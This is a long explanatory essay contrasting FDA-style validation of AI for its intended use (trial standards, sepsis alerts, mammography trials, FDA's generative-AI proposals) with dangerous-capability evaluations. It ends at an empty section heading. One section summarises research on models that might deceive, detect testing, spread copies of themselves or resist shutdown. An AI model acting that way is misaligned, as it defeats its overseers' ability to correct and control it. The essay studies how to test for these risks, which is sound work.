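# Testing AI for its intended use and testing it for dangerous capabilities

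## The two demands for testing

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "testing" can refer to two different practices. *Domain validation* means showing that an AI system performs well enough at a stated task, with its real users and in its real setting. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a weapon. Critics who find AI unreliable usually ask for domain validation, while people who worry about catastrophe usually want dangerous-capability evaluations done before a powerful model is released. Both groups often compare what they want to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets new medicines, which makes the two demands easy to confuse.

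A clinic might put a language model behind a chat window, where patients describe their symptoms and learn whether to see a doctor. A criminal might pay for access to the same model and ask it for help breaking into the clinic's records.

A researcher who wanted to validate the patient service would recruit people like those the clinic sees and let them type in their own words. She would count how many with a serious condition reached a doctor in time and how many people went needlessly, then compare the results with those for patients who had phoned a nurse. The screen layout and the patients' trust in what they read would both affect her result. A researcher worried about the break-in would bypass the chat window and connect the model to hacking tools. He would run it on a practice network with known weaknesses and work hard to make it succeed, as a real attacker would. Evaluators call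 that effort *elicitation*. Her result is an average over ordinary users, but he wants to know the most the model can do, so even one success in fifty attempts might alarm him.

### Models, systems and kinds of test

The clinic bought access to a model that a company had trained on a very large body of text. A *foundation model*, or general-purpose model, is a model trained on broad data that can be used as a base for many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, here the clinic.

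Patients use the model only as part of a *system*, which also includes the chat window, the clinic's written instructions and any filters that block unwanted answers. This matters to testers because small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features that the developer built in, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how companies and outsiders evaluate foundation models.

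Tests differ in how close they come to real use. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score for comparing models. In *red teaming*, people attack a system to find its flaws. *External validation* tests a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. It can rely entirely on old records, in which case nobody's treatment changes. In a *prospective trial*, researchers plan a study in advance and then follow real use as it happens. If they also assign people by lottery to have the AI or go without, the trial is *randomised*, which leaves little besides the AI and chance to explain a difference between the groups.

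A *pre-release test* is any of these that takes place before customers or the public can use the product. *Post-market surveillance* means collecting and analyzing failures and harms once the product is in use. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA receives voluntary reports about medicines from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, and its staff also search electronic health records for signs of harm.

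### The demand for trials in real use

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in Harvard Business Review (2021) for randomised trials of predictive algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or a prison sentence. She wrote that anyone can design such an algorithm and use it on people without evidence that it works, and that too often its defects come to light after the damage is done. Her example was an algorithm that led Michigan's unemployment insurance agency to falsely accuse 34,000 people of fraud.

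Her main argument concerns predictions that make themselves true. Suppose a widely used hiring algorithm rates an applicant as a poor prospect. No employer hires her, and a year later her record shows no successful job. The forecast would look correct when checked against that record, although it may have caused the outcome. Véliz proposes dividing applicants into two groups. The algorithm scores everyone, but its scores decide who gets hired only in the experimental group, while human recruiters decide in the control group. If low scorers in the control group go on to do well, the algorithm is probably faulty. Employers who followed the algorithm could never discover this from their own records, because they turned the low scorers away.

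Applicants whom the human recruiters also reject still leave no record, so the design catches only some of the algorithm's mistakes. The article's summary also overstates what trials can do when it says they would let us infer whether an AI predicts "on the basis of causation". Randomisation shows how using the algorithm affects hiring and careers, but not which features of an applicant the algorithm relied on or whether those features cause good work. Véliz also suggested an agency similar to the FDA to make sure algorithms are tested enough before anyone uses them on the public.

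Medical researchers had by then begun to write standards for trials of this kind, and in September 2020 an international group issued two. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented SPIRIT-AI, which covers the protocol, where investigators set out beforehand what they will do and why. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presented CONSORT-AI, which covers the published report of the results. Most of the published evidence on recent medical AI came from early tests on computers that did not affect any patient's care. In May 2019 the group found 316 trials of AI in the main US trial registry, of which investigators had completed 62 and published results for 7. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist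 on the team, wrote in the University of Birmingham's *Ensuring quality and safety in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for healthcare* that fewer than one per cent of the studies in the team's earlier review were designed or reported well enough to justify confidence in their results.

The group drew up 29 candidate items, put them to 103 specialists, patients and regulators in a survey, and kept those that won at least 80 per cent of the votes at a meeting of 31 people. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to an existing checklist for trial reports, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 to the one for protocols. Several items concern *intended use*, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which a maker offers a product. Under CONSORT-AI, investigators state what the AI is for, who will use it and at what point in a patient's care. They name the version of the algorithm and report whether it changed during the trial.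 They describe the skill users needed and how the AI's output entered into decisions. They also report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they did no such analysis.

A less obvious item covers which data were eligible for the trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, a short guide to both standards, gives the example of an AI that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. Investigators should say which patients were eligible and, separately, which X-rays. If they excluded blurred images without saying so, readers could not tell whether the system works in an ordinary hospital or only in ideal conditions.

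Both standards govern what investigators disclose. They do not require anyone to run a trial, and they set no pass mark. Investigators have followed them fairly well. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a later review of 65 randomised trials, found that the median trial reported 90 per cent of the CONSORT-AI items. Only 10 of the 65 mentioned using the standard, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. Investigators often left out the algorithm's version, without which a hospital cannot know whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial.

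Liu and colleagues noted that a hard-to-foresee mistake by an AI system could have "catastrophic consequences" if hospitals adopted the system at scale. They meant that the system could fail at its intended job many times over, and they called for robust surveillance after deployment.

### The demand for tests of dangerous capabilities

People who ask for dangerous-capability evaluations are concerned that a model could be good at harmful tasks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the case for these evaluations early and in full. Its 21 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research organisations.

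Shevlane and colleagues argued that a developer could produce a foundation model skilled at deception, cyberattack or weapons design without seeking those skills, because models pick up their abilities in training and some of these surprise the developer. A malicious user might then exploit the skills. The model might also apply them harmfully without such a user, if training had left it with tendencies that its developer did not intend, a failure known as *misalignment*. They therefore wanted two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations would show what the model can do, and *alignment evaluations* would show whether it is inclined to do harm, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

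By "extreme" they meant damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. They listed nine capabilities to look for:

- cyberattack
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- building other AI systems
- awareness of its own situation, including whether it is undergoing a test
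- spreading copies of itself and paying for their upkeep

As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues treated a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Because of this assumption, testers don't have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, and the maker's stated purpose becomes nearly irrelevant. They argued that a model with dangerous enough capabilities could pose a risk even in a setting that looks harmless, in response to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which sorted AI by the riskiness of its application.

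Before training a new model, developers would examine smaller or earlier models for warning signs. They would test the new model at intervals during training and again before release. They would continue to monitor it after release, because users find new applications and developers add new tools. Alarming results could lead a developer to pause training, hold the model back or release it with tighter controls. The developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors would all take part in the testing.

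Little of this existed in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own, and OpenAI's testers had tried GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

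Shevlane and colleagues did not think such tests could catch everything, because testers may fail to imagine how harm could come about, and a model may have abilities that nobody has yet learned to bring out. They also left out a problem that bears directly on the patient in the clinic, that of models "incompetently" performing important tasks, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness suited it better.

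The table compares the two kinds of test. A *capability threshold* in the table is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

| | Domain validation | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A finished system in a stated use, together with the people who use it | A foundation model, both alone and with added tools and filters |
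| Question asked | Does it do this job well enough, compared with what people do now? | Could it do severe harm, or help someone to do it? |
| Time of the test | Before adoption, on outside data and then in a trial; afterwards through surveillance | During training and before release; again after large changes |
| Tester | Independent investigators, the maker or the deployer; in some fields a regulator reviews the evidence | The developer, outside researchers, auditors or a government institute |
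| What counts as passing | The system reaches a level of accuracy or benefit that the investigators fixed in advance, with tolerable errors | Testers who try hard find no capability above the threshold, or the developer shows that its safeguards are strong enough |

### Who asks for which

Both demands came up at a hearing on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI methods, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post, quotes the exchange. Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might use it to kill everyone, and asked what they would do about it. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, and an agency with the power to recall products. Altman wanted a licensing agency, independent audits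 and "dangerous capability evaluations", such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. He added that licensing was meant for more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

Marcus's proposals go beyond domain validation. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, written a month later, Marcus (2023) proposed "something analogous to clinical trials" for large deployments. Companies would submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data. Audits after deployment would look for bias and medical misinformation. He also wanted to hold companies responsible for harm done with their tools, including "weaponized armies of bots committing cybercrimes".

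The AI Now Institute, a US group critical of the technology industry, leans much further towards domain validation. Its staff consulted specialists on the FDA and concluded that FDA-style review fits finished applications better than foundation models. They criticised red teaming as companies practise it because the company picks its own measures and looks only for risks, so the exercise cannot show that a product works. The institute wanted evidence of both safety and efficacy, as drug makers must supply.

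Some of the people most concerned about advanced AI have also asked for trials. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell did so in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre where Nitzberg was executive director, publicised the article in *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019). The three were concerned with the software that chooses what people see in a news feed, and proposed releasing it in stages, from simulations to a small group of users and then to the whole market. The method comes from medicine, but the harm they feared was political radicalisation across a society, which a trial that measured only how well the feed pleased its readers would have missed.

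In 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model because of the cyber risk, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him on models that might create vulnerabilities in business and government networks, a risk that falls under dangerous-capability evaluation. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it encourages developers to give the government early access to their models and disclaims any intention to set up mandatory licensing.

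Hatheway, writing between Hassett's remark and the order, thought federal testing focused too much on national security. She wanted universities and non-profit organisations, with their own computing power and money, to test models before and after deployment and publish the results. Her list of things to test for includes biased data and the integrity of public information, as well as national-security risks.

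## Intended use and general-purpose models

Someone has to write down what the clinic's chat window is for before anyone can run a trial of it. That purpose also matters in US law. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what the company says, how it designed the product and how it sells it. A company therefore can't escape review by leaving a use off the label if it advertises the product for that use. But an authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors are using it for something else.

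The FDA bases its definition of a generative AI device on the same section of the Act, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. A product containing it falls under device law only if the product meets the ordinary test for a device.

### How a stated use shapes a trial

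Suppose a company sells radiologists software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, for use in screening women aged 50 to 70 without symptoms. That description determines most of a clinical trial's design. The population is women of that age who come for routine screening. The comparator is a radiologist who reads the same images without the software. The endpoints are the number of cancers found and the number of healthy women called back for more tests. Investigators can also set the acceptable error in advance. For example, they might require that radiologists using the software miss no more cancers than they would without it and call back at most one extra woman in a hundred.

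The same false-alarm rate might make software unacceptable for screening but tolerable in a clinic for women who have found a lump, because a larger share of the clinic's patients have cancer. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of women who have cancer and 10 per cent of those who don't. If 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, it will correctly flag about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others, so only about one flagged woman in twenty has cancer. In the clinic, where perhaps 100 in 1,000 women have cancer, it would flag 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so half of those flagged would have cancer.

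Generative models can have a narrow use too. Cognita Chest X-Ray, for example, drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist to check. In 2026 the FDA gave it Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds development and review but does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Aidoc announced the same designation for a similar product, First Read. Investigators could design a trial of either product much as they would for the mammography software.

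Radiologists might use the mammography software differently from how the company described. *Actual use* is what they do with it, and the only way to learn it is to observe them. *Foreseeable use* is what a sensible maker could predict, including shortcuts and mistakes. For example, a tired radiologist might look only at the marked areas, or a hospital might run the software on 35-year-old women.

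Engineers also use the term *operational design domain* for the stated conditions within which a system is meant to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where engineers might design a car for highways in clear weather but not for city streets or snow. For the mammography software, the conditions might include a list of scanners and a minimum image quality. A hospital that screened the right women with an unlisted scanner would be following the intended use but operating outside the domain.

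### Khlaaf's argument

Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI in general. She was writing for Trail of Bits, a computer security company, and argued that without such an envelope nobody can assess the risk of a general model. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A safe system is one that does not harm people, property or the natural environment. Doing what its designers wanted is not enough, because a system can cause harm while working exactly as specified.
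2. To assess risk, an assessor lists the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm, and weighs the probability of each against its severity.
3. Hazards depend on the application. The same wrong answer can have different causes and consequences in a hospital and in an advertising agency.
4. A general model has an enormous number of possible applications, and nobody has stated which of them it is designed for.
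5. An assessor therefore cannot work through the hazards, and the risk of the model as a whole is "intractable".

She concluded that assessors should assess the risks of each intended use separately. Her precedent was aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She thought it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

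Khlaaf also described how an assessor would use the envelope. For each application, the assessor would consider the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer in patients with non-white skin because its training images do not properly represent some groups. She rated this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The developer would then change the system and the assessor would rate the hazard again, until no unacceptable risk remained.

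The argument works well against anyone who calls a general model safe without saying for what. Its remedy is less complete, because Khlaaf did not address how to estimate a hazard's probability, which she called an open problem for AI. An envelope shortens the list of hazards, but the assessor still has to find out how often each one occurs. Her argument also concerns the model's total risk, but an assessor who can't list every application might still learn whether the model can do one particular dangerous thing.

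### A chatbot that people ask about symptoms

A general chatbot comes with no description like the one for the mammography software. Its maker may offer it for writing, coding and conversation, but people also ask it about their symptoms. Investigators would have to decide for themselves whether the population was everyone with a phone or only adults who feel ill. They could compare the chatbot with a nurse, a search engine or no advice, and it might do well against one and badly against another. They would also have to decide which outcome mattered and how many errors were too many.

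They could still test one use, such as advising adults with new chest pain on whether to go to hospital. A parent could learn little from the result about whether to trust the chatbot on a child's dose of medicine. Under Khlaaf's remedy, that use would need a separate assessment, and the work would grow with every new use people found.

The maker may also deny that the chatbot is a device, since it makes no medical claims. The FDA could respond by looking at the design and marketing, but it hasn't drawn a clear line. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, lists this among the questions the agency left open when it wrote about generative AI.

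Now suppose the maker adds "talk to your doctor" to every answer. The words are some evidence of what the maker intends, but they may change the advice very little. A woman with chest pain might read that she probably has heartburn, that an antacid should help and that she should talk to her doctor. That advice could still keep her at home during a heart attack.

The FDA considered this disclaimer in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency noted that such a disclaimer may not make an output any less directive, according to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Advice can also direct a patient without using words such as "recommend" or "should". Investigators could test whether the disclaimer matters by showing it to a random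 half of users and counting how many in each half sought care. They would also need to count needless visits, since a chatbot that sent everyone to a doctor would burden clinics and frighten people who were well.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The discussion paper contains 26 questions for the public, who have until 19 October 2026 to answer. It has no legal force and is not draft guidance, but Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA centre that wrote it, has said the goal is formal policy guidance.

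Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports the FDA's view that features of generative AI can make a product's intended use harder to limit. A conversation might begin with general information about headaches and end with advice to stop taking a drug. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess such products over realistic conversations.

It proposed to place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts, and has four levels:

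- *Non-directive information*, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease.
- *Action-directing information*, such as advice to go to an emergency department.
- *Action under supervision*, where the software acts and a clinician oversees it.
- *Autonomous action*, where it acts alone.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries low risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust insulin, carries high risk even though the software only supplies information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry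 less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA asked whether functions for patients carry greater risk, because a patient may be less able than a clinician to judge whether an answer is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this question with the FDA's existing policy on software that supports clinical decisions, under which the FDA considers whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

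Adrienne Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likened the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in which makers weigh the probability and severity of harm. She reasoned that a wrong output is more likely to cause harm as human oversight decreases. But the grid does not measure how often the output is wrong. A chatbot that misjudges one case of chest pain in ten would fall in the same square as one that misjudges one in ten thousand. The grid can help to decide how much evidence a product needs, but testing is still needed to measure the error rate.

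### An examination for the finished device

Because software can be asked endless possible questions, the FDA is considering examining it somewhat as medicine examines doctors. Doctors pass examinations of their knowledge and reasoning and then practise under supervision, rather than being tested on every case they may meet. The comparable *competency assessment* for software would have two parts.

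The first part is benchmarking, which involves no patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and testers would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table gives examples from each group.

| Group | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Does the device recognise an emergency, stay within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and admit uncertainty? |
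| Clinical proficiency | Does it know current guidelines, ask useful follow-up questions and calculate doses correctly? |
| Generalisability | Does it give consistent answers to reworded questions, and work for people with different accents and levels of literacy? |
| Agentic conduct | If it carries out several steps by itself, does it notice errors in its tools and stop for human approval before an irreversible action? |

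Device makers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any language models used for grading, would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA also warned that the questions in public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not resemble real cases.

A device that does well on benchmarks could still fail in a busy clinic, so the second part is *clinical confirmation*. Testers might run the device on old patient records, or use *shadow deployment*, in which it runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output. They might also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's work on real cases, or run a prospective study. Where a case has no single correct answer, they could compare the device with a clinician panel's consensus or with a typical clinician. The FDA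 does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

The FDA would apply all this to the device as patients or clinicians will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted by Innolitics). The clinic's chat window and a rival's would therefore need separate assessments even if both companies bought access to the same model. The agency also asked about confidential files in which developers could describe their models to its reviewers, about updates to those models, and about accepting more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

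This approach only partly satisfies Khlaaf's demand for a bounded use. The assessment depends on the device's intended use, but testers would sample from an open range of conversations. The FDA justifies this sampling by analogy with human examinations. An examiner can assume that a doctor who treats ten kinds of chest pain correctly will probably manage an eleventh. A model might answer correctly on those ten and fail on the eleventh because a patient words it differently. The tests with reworded questions should catch some of these failures, and the clinical stage has to catch others.

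It isn't clear how many generative AI devices have gone through FDA review. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. If both are right, the one clear precedent avoided the difficulty by keeping medical decisions out of the language model.

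### Responses to the FDA's proposal

The FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, clinicians and companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The comments gave conflicting advice and numbered more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a news report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supported the two axes but found them too vague to apply consistently. It agreed that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive, and wanted the FDA to explain, with worked examples, what does. It feared that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design products around them and neglect the actual risk. It also opposed using the grid to decide a device's legal class.

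The Chamber objected to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change her medication now. The contrast is fair, but the FDA's first axis already covers it, because only the second tool directs an action. The same instruction would still be more dangerous when given to a patient who couldn't check it than to a doctor who could.

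The Chamber also objected to the word "competency" because it thought the word would suggest that software has general, human-like ability. It asked for tests of specific tasks under a defined intended use. On this point the Chamber, a business lobby, wants much the same thing as Khlaaf, a critic of the industry's safety claims. Part of its dispute with the FDA is about terminology, since the tasks it listed, such as gathering information from patients and recognising when to escalate, also appear among the FDA's ten elements.

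Innolitics, which sells help with such testing and so has a financial interest in the outcome, welcomed the competency assessment. It particularly liked shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same test. Lenz was less enthusiastic. She said that benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to what device engineers already call verification and validation, and that the new names might confuse people. Her more serious criticism was that the FDA had not explained how makers should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. She thought the FDA should have addressed this before discussing risk and testing. The requirements for the mammography software follow from the description of its use, but somebody has to invent the requirements for an open conversation.

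Lawyers also disagree about whether the FDA could carry out the plan under existing law. Lenz thought the proposals for testing before sale fit current processes, while Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that Congress would almost certainly have to change the statute.

### Purposes that no maker intends

A serious objection to basing all tests on intended use is that they can miss dangerous capabilities in the underlying model. No company offers a chatbot for breaking into hospital records, so a trial that followed the intended use would probably not test for that ability. It would recruit people with symptoms, who would be unlikely to ask for malicious code. The product could do very well in the trial even if the model behind it were very useful to a criminal. The FDA's benchmarks would include attempts to push a device beyond its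 purpose, but the agency would test the finished device, while a criminal would use the model directly.

Safety engineers can answer it with the concept of *foreseeable misuse*. Under ISO 14971, device makers must consider uses they did not intend but that could result from predictable human behaviour, including deliberate misuse. A developer can predict that some customers will want help with hacking. An assessor could then describe that misuse as precisely as any medical use. The user might be a novice with paid access to the model, the comparator might be the same person without access, and the endpoint might be whether that person gets into a practice copy of a small hospital's network. Khlaaf's method allows for this, because she regarded a security threat as a kind of hazard and thought a safety assessment could include an analysis of attackers.

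A test for dangerous capabilities can cover only the misuses the assessor thinks of. An attacker looks for a model's weak points and can try another method if the first fails, whereas radiologists have no reason to seek out the conditions in which mammography software fails. It is also harder to decide how much error is acceptable. In breast screening, the women who risk a false alarm may also benefit from an early diagnosis, but patients whose records a criminal steals with a model's help may never have used the model. The FDA could not require the test under device law, because helping a hacker is not a medical purpose.

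The concept of foreseeable misuse is useful for deciding what to test in a general chatbot. The maker can predict questions about chest pain at least as easily as requests for malicious code, and could test the answers to both without calling the product a medical device.

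## Accuracy, usefulness and benefit in the real setting

A maker who compared a chatbot's answers about chest pain with those of doctors would learn how often the chatbot was right. She would not learn whether patients understood the answers, or whether fewer of them died of heart attacks. People who say that an AI system works may be making any of three claims:

- *Accuracy*: the system's output is correct.
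- *Usefulness*: people make better decisions with the system than without it.
- *Benefit*: outcomes improve, for example because patients live longer or recover sooner.

An accurate system can be useless, because a patient may misread a correct answer or a doctor may already know what the software tells her. Better decisions don't always bring a benefit, since most people with a cold recover whatever their doctor prescribes. Software that makes more mistakes than a radiologist could still help her if it makes them on different scans.

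The table matches the claims to the studies that can support them.

| Study | What researchers do | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the system on old cases whose answers they know | Accuracy on cases like those |
| External validation | Test it on data from places or times that played no part in building it | Accuracy elsewhere |
| Shadow deployment, or silent running | Run it on live cases and hide the output from staff | Accuracy under working conditions, with late or missing data |
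| Prospective study without randomisation | Follow real use as it happens | Accuracy and patterns of use; usefulness or benefit only if the groups are otherwise alike |
| Randomised trial | Decide by lottery who works with the system | Usefulness or benefit, depending on what the researchers measure |

### An alert for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model based on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's score passed the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed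 the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

A common summary of accuracy is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

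The team also examined whether doctors learned anything new from the alerts. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not already received timely antibiotics. Each of the other patients with sepsis had either been missed by the model or been given antibiotics in time.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That figure concerns benefit, which the Michigan team did not measure, and the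 association could also reflect other improvements in care.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to the new version. The old version ran silently alongside it. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

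To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. The threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with thresholds set for each site, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

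Doctors could see the new version's alerts during the study, which makes the version's accuracy harder to measure. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and then appear correct because of them, much as Véliz's hiring algorithm could make its own predictions come true. Rates of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the model saved lives.

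Other researchers have tested sepsis alerts by randomising patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 598 emergency patients. The hospital combined an alert in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. This is evidence of usefulness and benefit, although it doesn't separate the alert's effect from the pharmacist's.

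### Mammography in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested software much like the mammography product in the earlier example. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's main results in January 2026. Investigators randomised 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

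In earlier reports from the trial, radiologists using the AI found 29 per cent more cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The investigators therefore chose *interval cancers* as their main endpoint, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

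This was a *non-inferiority* trial, meaning that its main aim was to show that the new method was not appreciably worse than the old one. The investigators decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end was below 1.20, so the AI method met the criterion for non-inferiority.

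But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts them by 12 per cent overstates the certainty of a difference between 82 cases and 93. The evidence that screening with AI catches a larger share of cancers is stronger. Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of all cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. However, this calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would have stayed harmless.

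Breast radiologists are in short supply, so saving their time is a benefit in itself. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method. The results don't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, and a country where only one radiologist reads each scan would need a different comparison.

### Chatbots and the public

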